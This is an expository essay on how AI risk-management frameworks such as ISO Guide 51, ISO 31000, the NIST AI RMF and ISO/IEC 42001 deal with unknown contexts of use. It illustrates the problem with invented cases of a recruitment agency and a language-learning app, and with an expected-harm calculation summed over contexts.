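# How AI risk frameworks handle hazards when the context of use is unknown at release

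## What a risk assessment needs to know about use

Risk management means working out what harm a product or activity could do, how likely that harm is, and what to do about it. Most of its methods start with questions about what the product is for, who will use it, and where. A kettle manufacturer can answer these questions before selling any kettles, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model can't fully answer them before release. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "general-purpose AI" as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Businesses and private users use such models for tasks the developer never considered, many of which appear only after release.

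At release, the developer doesn't know the context of use, meaning who will use a system, for what task, in what setting, with what tools and with how much human oversight. One response is to judge risk later, when someone closer to the work knows how the system is used. The risk framework of NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology), the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act's rules for AI systems all take this approach. Another response is to have the developer anticipate uses before release, as in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models and NIST's guidance on misuse. Several leading developers have also written frontier safety policies, under which they judge a model by what it can do, regardless of who uses it. The choice between these approaches depends largely on evidence about how well tests before release predict harm in use, which harms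 tests of dangerous abilities miss, and who can see and correct what happens after release.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write product-safety standards. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and the IEC is its counterpart for electrical technology. In Guide 51, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

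The difference between hazard and risk matters for AI. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. The risk is great in a rowboat and small in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. With a chat model, a comparable hazard would be a confident, wrong answer about a drug dose. A pharmacist who checks the answer against a reference book runs a small risk, while a patient alone at home who asks the same model the same question and gets the same answer runs a much larger one.

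Guide 51 defines harm narrowly for this purpose. A job applicant wrongly rejected by software has suffered no injury to health or damage to property, so on a strict reading there is no harm to assess. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general guideline that practitioners call ISO 31000, defines risk far more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. But those objectives belong to the organisation doing the assessment, so harm to strangers enters mainly through the organisation's obligations and its consultation with outsiders. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but prefers Guide 51 for content, because Guide 51 focuses on protecting people. For AI, it is sensible to keep Guide 51's pairing of probability and severity and to let "harm" cover lost opportunities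 and violated rights as well as injuries.

Guide 51 defines intended use as use that follows the information supplied with the product or, if there is none, generally understood patterns of usage. EU law has a similar term, "intended purpose", which is based on what the provider's documents state. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, including the behaviour of children, older people and people with disabilities. For AI, it also includes the predictable results of a system's interaction with other systems.

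Both definitions rely on experience. ISO/IEC tell standards writers to consider uses readily predictable from "the collective experience of the end user population". Kettles have had such a population for generations, but a model with new abilities has none on the day it is released, and its documentation may describe its use only as "a wide range of tasks". An assessor can draw on experience with earlier models, but this helps less with uses that the new abilities make possible for the first time than with familiar ones.

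An unforeseen use is one that the developer's risk assessment did not name before release. The term does not imply that the omission was excusable, because some unforeseen uses are ones that any competent outsider would have named.

### The cycle, and the fact about use that each step needs

ISO 31000 applies to any organisation and any type of risk. It is guidance, so auditors cannot certify a company against it. ISO confirmed the 2018 text in 2023 but has since marked it for revision, and the third edition of *Risk management* had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. Guide 51 is older but still in use, and IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements it for settings where people and machines jointly keep risk low. ISO 31000 and Guide 51 describe nearly the same cycle. An organisation sets the scope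 and context, identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how bad it would be, evaluates whether the risk is tolerable, reduces it if it is not, and continues to monitor it.

The assessor first sets the scope and context, and needs most of the basic facts to do so. ISO/IEC start with the likely users, "including vulnerable consumers and others affected by the product", then consider the intended use and the foreseeable misuse. For the kettle, the users are households, the bystanders include toddlers who pull cords, the intended use is boiling water, and a foreseeable misuse is heating soup. Machinery engineers are stricter. ISO's draft standard on machine safety puts setting the limits of the machine (what it will do, in what space, for how long) before the search for hazards, which would otherwise have no natural end.

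The next step is to identify hazards, which requires knowing what people will actually do with the product and in what order. Under Guide 51, the assessor looks for hazards at every stage and in all conditions of use, from installation through repair to disposal. Boiling water is a hazard during pouring, and so is steam when the kettle stands under a cupboard. An assessor who knew only that the device heats water to 100 degrees, and nothing about kitchens, would miss the steam hazard.

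Analysing a risk means estimating the probability and severity of harm. Guide 51 breaks probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. All three depend partly on use. Exposure depends on how many people use the product and how often. The chance of avoiding harm depends on who is present and whether they would notice the problem. For example, a wrong figure is an annoyance in a draft that an accountant reviews but causes a loss in a payment that goes out automatically. ISO concedes in its 2018 guideline that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, and advises combining techniques where the consequences could be severe.

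Evaluation compares the estimated risk with a tolerable level, which varies with the setting. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context on the current values of society, and notes that employers can use training and protective equipment to control risks at work to an extent that isn't possible at home. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples from mature industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Both limits are set per unit of use. The right unit for a chat model is unclear, since an hour of poetry and an hour of medical questions have little in common. Ziosi and colleagues observe that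 developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards, as a proxy for a limit on risk.

When a risk is too high, Guide 51 puts inherently safe design first among the remedies, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. It uses this order because experience shows that guards can fail or be defeated and that people do not always follow instructions. To choose among the remedies, an assessor has to know who will be able to act and how users will respond to a warning. Inherently safe design is especially hard to apply to general-purpose models. A kettle-maker can remove a hazard by fitting a switch that cuts the power when the kettle boils dry, without making the kettle less useful. But a model uses much the same ability to compare two job applicants as to compare two insurance policies,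 so a developer that removed that ability would spoil thousands of harmless uses.

ISO calls for monitoring at every stage of the process. This requires knowing how people actually use the product, as opposed to how the assessor expected them to use it. But ISO/IEC warn standards writers that a short or missing incident history does not necessarily imply a low risk. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. Testers who find nothing may have lacked the time or the access.

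The loop as a whole also limits what "safe" can mean. ISO/IEC define it as protection from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, and call the common public reading, protection from all hazards, a misunderstanding. An assessment therefore covers only the hazards on its list, and the list includes only hazards from uses that someone has imagined.

### A chat model, a recruiter and a language app

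Information about use is harder to gather when several companies stand between the people who train a model and the people it affects. A model is a trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI system is a model together with the interface, tools and instructions through which people use it, and the same model can be part of hundreds of systems.

The developer trains the model. In EU law, a provider is whoever develops a model or system and places it on the market under their own name. A downstream provider is a company that builds a system on a model, usually one made by somebody else. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses a system under their own authority, other than for private purposes. The end user interacts with the system directly, and its results can also affect people who never use it.

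In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a general chat model and sells access through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send the model text and receive its replies. Before release, the developer's staff assess the uses they expect: drafting and editing, summarising documents, writing code, and answering customers' questions. They test the model on all of these and it does well.

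Some months later, a recruitment agency connects the model to its files. A recruiter there pastes in a job description and two hundred CVs, and the model returns a ranked list. The recruiter calls the top ten. The other applicants hear nothing and do not know that software was involved.

In the same months, another company builds an app for practising foreign languages, with the model as a patient conversation partner. Learners talk to it daily, and some begin to raise subjects outside their lessons. A few turn to it in a mental-health crisis, sometimes in a language they speak badly. The app's makers wrote instructions for correcting grammar but none for responding to a learner in danger.

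The developer's risk assessment named neither use. The model's parameters have not changed since it passed the tests, but the task, the users and the setting have, and so has whether a competent person looks at the output before it matters. The recruitment agency built its own tool and also uses it, so it is both a downstream provider and a deployer. Ziosi and colleagues find such overlap throughout the field. ISO/IEC 42001 has each organisation work out its role as producer, provider or customer of AI, but some large companies are both producer and provider, and customers who retrain a model for their own sector start to look like producers. No standard method yet exists for listing who depends on whom, which Ziosi and colleagues say leaves blind spots where one company's product joins another's.

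Bengio and colleagues write that when many sectors use one model, developers, regulators and policymakers struggle to understand the full range of its applications, and comprehensive testing before release becomes very difficult.

### Expected harm as a sum over contexts

Testing the common uses is not always enough, even if the uses missing from the list are rare. A short calculation shows when it falls short.

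Engineers often express risk as an expected value. The textbook chapter TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives the standard form: for each scenario, multiply the probability by the consequence, then add up the results. For a product with many uses, the natural scenarios are its contexts of use, and each context also needs a count of how often it occurs. With n for the number of uses in a context, p for the probability of harm in one such use, and s for the severity of that harm, the formula is:

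expected harm = n₁p₁s₁ + n₂p₂s₂ + n₃p₃s₃ + …

The sum includes every context in which people use the product, even those no assessor has written down. It holds whether or not harms in different sessions are independent, because the expected value of a total is always the sum of the expected values.

Suppose a model handles ten million sessions and the developer's assessment listed the contexts of all but 10,000 of them. The numbers below are invented, and the units of severity are arbitrary.

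| Context | Sessions (n) | Chance of harm per session (p) | Severity (s) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | 9,990,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | about 10 |
| Unlisted uses | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | | | about 110 |

The unlisted uses make up 0.1% of sessions but cause about 91% of the expected harm. A developer that tested only the listed uses, even perfectly, would report about 10 units of expected harm and underestimate the total by a factor of eleven.

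Each unlisted session in this example is, on average, 10,000 times as harmful as a listed one, and the conclusion depends entirely on that ratio. If unlisted uses were no more dangerous than listed ones, they would add only a hundredth of a unit of harm and could be ignored. At the given ratio, about 1,000 unlisted sessions in ten million would match the harm from all the rest. Rare uses can therefore account for most of the harm, but whether they do for any real model is an empirical question.

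Unlisted uses may tend to be riskier than average. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness of a hazard as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. A developer that lists a use can train the model for it, test it and write instructions. An unlisted use has only the protection that carries over from this work. This tendency has many exceptions, and most unlisted uses of a chat model, such as planning a birthday party, are surely harmless.

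Sampling real sessions would not quickly settle the matter. In the invented figures, about twenty of the ten million sessions are harmful, ten from listed uses and ten from unlisted ones. A reviewer who read 1,000 sessions at random would have about a 0.2% chance of finding even one. Counting incidents would also mislead, because listed and unlisted uses would appear equally harmful until someone weighted the incidents by severity.

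A single total also loses information. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to describe risk as probability *and* consequence rather than probability *times* consequence, because multiplying them can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance. They define risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence, and they want decision-makers to look at the whole set, or at a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of damage. They also allow damage to have several dimensions, which the invented case requires because an unfair rejection and a suicide do not belong on one scale. Any severity score that put them on one would present a moral judgement as a measurement. The sum is useful for the narrower purpose of showing what an assessment misses when it leaves out a context.

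### Four ways of not knowing the use

Developers can lack different kinds of information about how a system will be used. The formula helps distinguish these gaps because each affects a different part of it.

Sometimes the developer knows what a model will be used for but not how common each use will be. It may have tested drafting, coding and customer service, and have a fair estimate of p and s for each, but not know whether coding will be 5% of sessions or 50%, which leaves n uncertain. Software engineers have dealt with this problem for decades by estimating an "operational profile", a description of how often users will use each function, and testing in proportion to it. The profile is often wrong at first, but anyone who can see usage records can correct it fairly soon.

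The developer may also have failed to assess a use that people can name. In that case p and s are missing, although n might be easy to guess. Ranking job applicants is an example. Anyone in recruitment would have predicted it, but it was left off the list because nobody from that trade helped write the list. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, calls such cases "unknown knowns", meaning that the assessor lacks knowledge that others have. He separates them from events that assessors considered but dismissed because the probability seemed negligible. An AI developer can make that mistake too, by listing "emotional conversations" and setting the probability to zero. In both cases the developer can fix the problem before release by asking more people and testing more uses, but cost and time are obstacles.

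If nobody anywhere has named the use, however, the formula lacks a whole term, and nothing in it shows that the term is missing. The US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made such "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing in 2002, though Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) note that engineers were already familiar with the distinction between known and unknown unknowns in the 1950s. It is arguable whether the language app is an example. People were already known to confide in chatbots, but the detail that they would do so in halting Spanish, to a program whose instructions concern verb endings, tends to come to light only when it happens.

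Kaplan and Garrick thought even this gap was manageable. Critics of a well-known study of nuclear reactor safety had objected that a finite list of scenarios cannot cover the infinite possibilities, so it may always leave out the dangerous one. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its probability like that of any other scenario, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Analysts always have some evidence about this category, because they know that nothing in it has happened yet. Any scenario that had happened would already be listed separately.

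The answer works better for reactors than for a newly released model. The simplest version of the calculation starts by treating every possible frequency as equally likely, so n trials without an event give an expected frequency of 1/(n + 2). After 10,000 uneventful reactor-years, that is about one in 10,000 per year. For a model with no history of use, n is zero and the expected frequency is one half, which comes entirely from the starting assumption. The method also requires that somebody would notice the event. A reactor accident is hard to miss, but the applicants at the bottom of the recruiter's list don't know there is anything to report.

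Kaplan and Garrick's second, stronger reply to the critics was that every alternative to building reactors also has unlisted scenarios, so incompleteness alone is not a reason to choose one option over another. The same applies to withholding a model, which also has consequences that nobody has listed. However, the reply assumes that the unlisted part is about the same size for every option, and a product that millions of people can use for almost any task may well have a larger unlisted part than most.

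Finally, a list that was complete when the developer wrote it may have gone out of date. Models gain tools or further training after release. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what these systems can do depends on their context, how people prompt them, the tools companies attach and the other software they interact with. So p and s can change without any new use. Suppose the recruitment agency connects the model to its email account so that the model can send rejections itself. The model still ranks applicants from the same pool, but the recruiter no longer looks over the ranking before rejections go out, and so can't rescue the occasional applicant from the bottom of it as before.

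## Judging risk in the setting of use: the NIST framework

When the recruitment agency let its model send rejections by email, it raised the risk to applicants without changing the model. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that nobody can judge a model's risk in isolation, and that the people who deploy the model should assess it. NIST's framework for managing AI risk follows much the same reasoning.

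### The case for judging risk in use

Traditional safety engineers also assess a system in its context of use, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. For a self-driving car, they specify an "operational design domain", which covers conditions such as the road layout, speed limits and weather. McDermid and colleagues call this "downstream" safety. Research on the most advanced AI models is typically "upstream". Researchers ask whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever application it ends up in.

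The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions have no meaning until someone specifies a context. Their main example is phishing, where an attacker emails people to trick them into opening something harmful. The email itself is ordinary. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, and the attacker never shows that page to the model. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, which would also take the tool away from marketing staff.

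Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general, so a model that was certain not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist could use a model that never produced a falsehood by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding misleading context afterwards. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

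In each example, the harm depends on facts that appear in neither the request nor the reply. Attackers can withhold those facts, and honest users rarely have a reason to supply them. Any rule trained into the model will therefore block some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse placed where attackers use the outputs, as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses already are.

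NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) calls AI systems "socio-technical" because their risks arise from the technology combined with how people use it, who operates it, what other AI systems it interacts with and the society around it. An evaluator who accepts this view needs several kinds of evidence. In a pilot of its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, NIST (2025) combined different kinds of measurements in "measurement trees" that others can adapt to their own concerns.

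Narayanan and Kapoor state several limits to their argument. They are writing mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used. They originally included intimate images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a request doesn't show whether the person depicted consented. They also think it makes sense to study models themselves to understand the harm from people relying on flawed legal or medical advice.

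This last concession matters for the recruiter and the language app because nobody in either case is misusing the model. The setting still makes a large difference, since a ranking of applicants does little damage as a rough first sort but a lot as a final decision. But if the model ranks people unfairly, or replies badly to a learner in despair, it has a fault that its developer could find and fix.

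Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either across the board. This seems right, because those who know enough to judge a risk may not be those best placed to reduce it. For example, a developer that trains its model to respond well to any mention of suicide protects users of apps it has never heard of. Narayanan and Kapoor do not dismiss such work, but they would not rely on it.

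### Govern, Map, Measure, Manage

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the framework, which NIST released in January 2023. Organisations of any size, in any sector, can adopt it voluntarily. NIST defines risk much as Guide 51 does, but also counts harm to communities, organisations and society. The framework does not set a tolerable level of risk. Organisations follow the law and the norms of their sector where these exist, and otherwise choose a reasonable level themselves.

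NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the working part of the framework, lists numbered outcomes for an organisation to achieve under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The outcomes are not a checklist. NIST expects most organisations to put Govern in place first and then start on Map, but they may follow a different order.

Under Govern, an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risk, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, collects feedback from outsiders and plans for failures in other companies' technology. A developer can do most of this before it knows how people will use its systems.

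In the Map function, the organisation establishes the context, and most of this work depends on knowing how the system will be used. For Map 1.1, the organisation documents the system's intended purposes, its types of users and their expectations, the laws and norms that apply, and the settings where people will deploy it. For Map 3.3, it specifies the "targeted application scope", the range of uses it intends. For Map 5.1, it estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact, using expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. In the sum over contexts, Map 1.1 supplies the list of contexts, and Map 5.1 supplies the probability and severity for each.

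Once Map is complete, NIST expects the organisation to know enough about context to make an initial "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. A developer that can't describe the context will therefore struggle to make this decision, which comes before the outcomes on testing.

The Measure function covers testing. Under Measure 2.3, the organisation demonstrates the system's performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, so it must know those conditions. Under Measure 1.1, it chooses ways to measure the risks it listed under Map, starting with the most significant, and records any it will not or cannot measure. At this stage, the organisation does not test uses that nobody listed under Map. Measure 3.1 partly makes up for this by having the organisation keep tracking unanticipated risks after deployment.

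Under Manage, the organisation decides whether the system achieves its intended purposes and should go ahead, then deals with the risks in order of priority. Manage 2.3 covers responding to a newly discovered risk, and Manage 2.4 covers switching off a system whose behaviour doesn't fit its intended use. An app maker can do both for its own app, but the developer of the underlying model can do them only if it finds out what is happening in the app and still controls the model. It loses that control when it publishes the model for download.

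### Mapping the language app twice

In the invented example of the language app, the answers depend heavily on who gives them. The table lists what the model's developer and the app's maker could each honestly write under five of the Map outcomes.

| Map outcome | Model developer, before release | App maker, before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Purposes, users, settings | Drafting, summarising, coding and customer service; users and settings mostly unknown | Conversation practice for language learners, usually alone and on a phone |
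| 2.2 The system's knowledge limits, and human oversight of its output | Limits known from its own tests; oversight unknown | Limits known only from the developer's documents; nobody checks a reply before the learner reads it |
| 3.3 Targeted scope | "A wide range of tasks" | Conversation and grammar correction in six languages |
| 4.1 Risks from components | Data and software that it chose itself | A model that it cannot inspect |
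| 5.1 Likelihood and magnitude of impacts | Estimates for the four expected uses only | Estimates based on similar apps and public incident reports |

The developer has to leave the settings and the human oversight largely blank, and it can describe the scope only in terms that rule nothing out. It could narrow the scope on paper by declaring the model unsuitable for people in a mental-health crisis, but a learner in a crisis is unlikely to read the terms of use before using the model. Under Map 5.1, the developer has nothing to write about language practice because it never identified that use.

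The developer still has to make its go/no-go decision. The four expected uses look acceptable, so it releases the model, which makes the language app possible even though the developer hasn't assessed it. The alternative would be to withhold the model because of blanks that every general-purpose model has. NIST says that development and deployment should stop where risks are unacceptable, but it gives no rule for this situation, where the blanks leave the level of risk unknown.

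The app maker can fill in much more, and it has less excuse for writing instructions that don't cover learners in danger. If it had looked for public incident reports, as Map 5.1 suggests, it would have learned that people confide in chatbots. It could then have tested the app with distressed messages in clumsy Spanish under Measure 2.3. It would still depend on the developer for knowledge of the model, and would need to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

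### What NIST concedes about visibility and unintended use

NIST acknowledges that the developer of a system "often will not have information" about its eventual uses. In its introduction to Map, it adds that people in charge of one part of the process often cannot fully see or control the others, which makes it hard to anticipate impacts reliably.

NIST also notes that a company deploying somebody else's model may not recognise that its use carries different risks from those the developer had in mind. The developer may not reveal how it measured risk, and the two companies may measure it in ways that don't match. NIST warns too that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation, a claim that later experiments have tested.

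These admissions weaken the claim that the people near a use are the ones who can judge its risk. They know the setting, but the developer knows how it trained the model and where the model failed in testing. Estimating the probability of harm in the language app would require both kinds of knowledge. NIST answers that everyone involved shares responsibility. Under the framework, an organisation documents the remaining risks for those who acquire its system (Manage 1.4) and reports incidents to others involved (Manage 4.3). But no outcome specifically calls for the app maker to tell the developer, before anything goes wrong, what the app is for.

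NIST similarly names the problem of use beyond the intended purpose but leaves each organisation to choose a method for handling it. It says that a robust system should minimise potential harm even in an unexpected setting, and it lists "off-label use" among the risks that earlier guidance couldn't handle. It also recommends consulting people outside the development team during Map, partly to anticipate risks from unintended uses. Ziosi and colleagues find the available methods for anticipating misuse immature, especially for the most advanced models. They write that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, and that developers are inconsistent in publishing model cards, the documents that set out a model's intended uses and limitations.

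### What the Generative AI Profile adds

NIST wrote the 2023 framework for all kinds of AI systems and acknowledged at the time that existing guidance could not deal with generative AI. In July 2024 it published a companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. A profile applies the framework's four functions to a particular setting or technology. This one is "cross-sectoral", meaning it covers a technology that many sectors use, and it describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

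The twelfth risk concerns the value chain, the series of companies between the original developer and the end user. Companies may build other firms' components into their products in ways that nobody can trace, or fail to vet their suppliers properly. Those further down the chain then can't tell what they are relying on or who is accountable for it. In the language app, the model is such a component, and learners may be unable to find out which model they are talking to.

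NIST traces many of the risks of generative AI to human behaviour, including "unsafe repurposing" by people who may mean no harm, as in the recruiter's case. It also acknowledges that some risks are unknown and so hard to scope, while others are known but hard to estimate because the users, uses, inputs and outputs vary so widely. The sum over contexts therefore omits the unknown risks and includes uncertain values for the others.

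The profile's most useful addition may be the distinction between risks at the level of a model or system, risks in a specific use, and risks across an "ecosystem" of organisations. One of NIST's examples of an ecosystem risk is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. Suppose fifty recruitment agencies rank applicants with one model. Each maps its own use carefully and finds a small chance of unfairly rejecting a good applicant. None can see that the same applicant is at the bottom of all fifty lists, which is far worse for that person than a single rejection. A developer or regulator with a view across the agencies might notice the pattern.

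NIST limited the profile to risks for which evidence already existed and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The actions it suggests are mainly about governance, tracing where content came from, testing before deployment and disclosing incidents. Existing evidence gives the guidance a factual basis, but it goes out of date quickly. On biological weapons, NIST relied on studies in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine offers, and the models in those studies are now more than two years old.

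The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) responds to NIST's plan for a standard on testing and evaluation. The Forum, a non-profit supported by the industry, urges NIST to write separate, detailed guidance for advanced general-purpose systems. NIST's draft guidance on misuse (NIST AI 800-1) and a profile by researchers at Berkeley are both for developers of such systems.

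### Profiles for particular uses

A use-case profile, unlike a cross-sectoral one, applies the framework to a single setting. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) gives hiring and fair housing as examples. An organisation can also write one profile of how it manages risk now and another of how it wants to manage it, then plan how to close the gap. NIST prescribes no template for any of these profiles.

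A use-case profile is useful because people who know a trade can work out much of Map once for everyone in it. The recruitment agency would learn from a good hiring profile that rejected applicants rarely find out why, that discrimination law applies, and that someone should check the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. This would fix gaps where a use goes unassessed because nobody from the trade helped to write the list. Profiles would help less with uses that fall between trades. The makers of the language app would probably look for a profile on education, but they would need one on mental health for the way the app is used on some evenings.

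NIST is now preparing a profile for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), dated 7 April 2026, explains that the profile will point infrastructure operators to practices for managing risk and then help them communicate their requirements to developers and others in the supply chain. Developers would then learn from operators how a system will be used, and would have less to guess. The note's examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested limits, and plant-monitoring systems whose operators watch for conditions in which they have not verified the system.

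Some of the requirements could be hard for general-purpose models to meet. Sheh and Stanley mention the need for deterministic behaviour, which means that the same input always produces the same output. Developers usually set chat models to choose their words partly at random. An operator who knows the use and takes the requirement seriously might reasonably decide against such a model for some tasks. Operators also differ in how much they can demand from a supplier. A large electricity company can write its requirements into a contract, but a small recruitment agency generally has to accept the developer's standard terms. The April document sets out aims and requests input, and the practices have yet to come.

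### How far the revision has got

NIST had expected to formally review version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* by 2028, but the White House told it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its future work. The framework's web page still offers version 1.0, with a notice that a revision is under way. The new version may also use different vocabulary, since NIST is adding the term "super intelligence" to its communications under an executive order of 29 September 2026.

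Work on testing has moved faster. In August 2026 NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a method for organisations that want to build tests around their own goals, and took comments until 6 October. An organisation works through four stages to design test events and tools that produce data on whatever it wants to measure. The method should help an app maker with Measure 2.3, but it offers less to a developer that doesn't yet know whose goals its model will serve.

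The White House's instructions could affect the Map function, although they did not ask for changes to how the framework handles context of use. Map 1.2 says the people who establish the context should reflect "demographic diversity and broad domain and user experience expertise". NIST could delete "demographic diversity" and keep the rest. A team would then still have a reason to consult a recruiter about ranking applicants, but less reason to include someone who has had to ask for help in a second language.

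## ISO/IEC 42001 and the limits of an organisation's scope

NIST does not certify organisations that follow its framework, so an app maker that has worked through Map can only assure customers itself that it has done so. It could instead adopt ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) and have an outside auditor check its work. This standard also leaves much of the job of judging risk to organisations close to the use. Each organisation defines its scope, which is the set of AI activities it will answer for.

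### What the certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run part of its affairs. It shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with ISO's standards on quality and information security. An auditor applying a management-system standard to a kettle-maker would check that the company has a procedure for testing kettles, follows it, keeps records and corrects what goes wrong, whereas an engineer applying a product standard would test the kettle itself. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), notes that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

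Private certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits. Their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, separates auditing from consultancy. According to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board, a certification body may lecture on public courses if it gives only generic information. It may also visit a client before the audit, but only to determine the audit's scope and the client's readiness.

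The standard gives organisations a lot of freedom. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, calls the standard "light on detail", and Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that it mandates no specific AI controls.

### From context to controls

Under clause 4.1, an organisation considers the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and determines its role in relation to them, such as producer, provider or customer. ISO/IEC class deployers as producers, so the recruitment agency could be both a producer and a customer. An organisation's role can determine which requirements apply to it and to what extent.

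The organisation then identifies the people and bodies with an interest in its AI systems, and decides which of their requirements it will address (4.2). Next it sets and documents the boundaries of its management system (4.3). According to a note to the definitions, if the organisation is part of a larger entity, the word "organization" refers only to the part within the scope. A company of 5,000 people could therefore seek a certificate for a team of forty, and every later clause would apply only to that team.

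Within that scope, the organisation assesses risk according to each system's domain, application context and intended use (6.1.1). It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, estimates the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and estimates a "realistic likelihood" where it can (6.1.2). Risk has the broad ISO 31000 meaning by default, but an organisation may use Guide 51's definition instead.

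Clause 6.1.4 adds a separate AI system impact assessment, which starts from the people affected. It covers the consequences of a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and considers the technical and societal context of deployment. The organisation must consider the results in its risk assessment. A general-purpose developer can list many foreseeable misuses, but it can describe the context of deployment only for its own products. The organisation repeats both assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes (8.2 and 8.4).

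To reduce the risks it has found, the organisation chooses controls and compares them with a reference list in Annex A. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability", with reasons for each control it includes or leaves out (6.1.3). One acceptable reason for leaving a control out is that the risk assessment did not find it necessary. If the assessment omits a use, it also omits the risks of that use, and the organisation can truthfully record that the assessment found no need for controls on them.

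Several Annex A controls concern what passes between companies. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), the Australian edition, gives guidance on each control under the matching number in Annex B. The table shows how the two companies in the invented recruitment case might apply these controls.

| Control | Model developer | Recruitment agency |
|---|---|---|
| A.8.2 Information for users | Publish instructions and known limits | Tell recruiters what the tool does badly |
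| A.9.4 Intended use | Keep its own use of the model within the documented purpose | Keep recruiters within the documented purpose |
| A.10.2 Allocating responsibilities | State which checks it leaves to customers | Agree to those checks and assign staff to them |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Vet the companies that supply its data | Vet the developer |
| A.10.4 Customers | Learn what agencies need from the model | Learn what employers need from a shortlist |

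### Guidance on intended use and misuse

Two companion documents explain how to do the assessments. Both are guidance, so a company can ignore them and still earn the certificate.

ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, adapts the steps of ISO 31000 to AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC's AI standards of that year, like NIST's framework, emphasise stating a system's intended use at the start. ISO/IEC 23894 also calls for organisations to identify stakeholders well beyond their customers, including suppliers, end users, civil society groups, affected communities and society at large. An agency that followed this guidance would at least list applicants as stakeholders.

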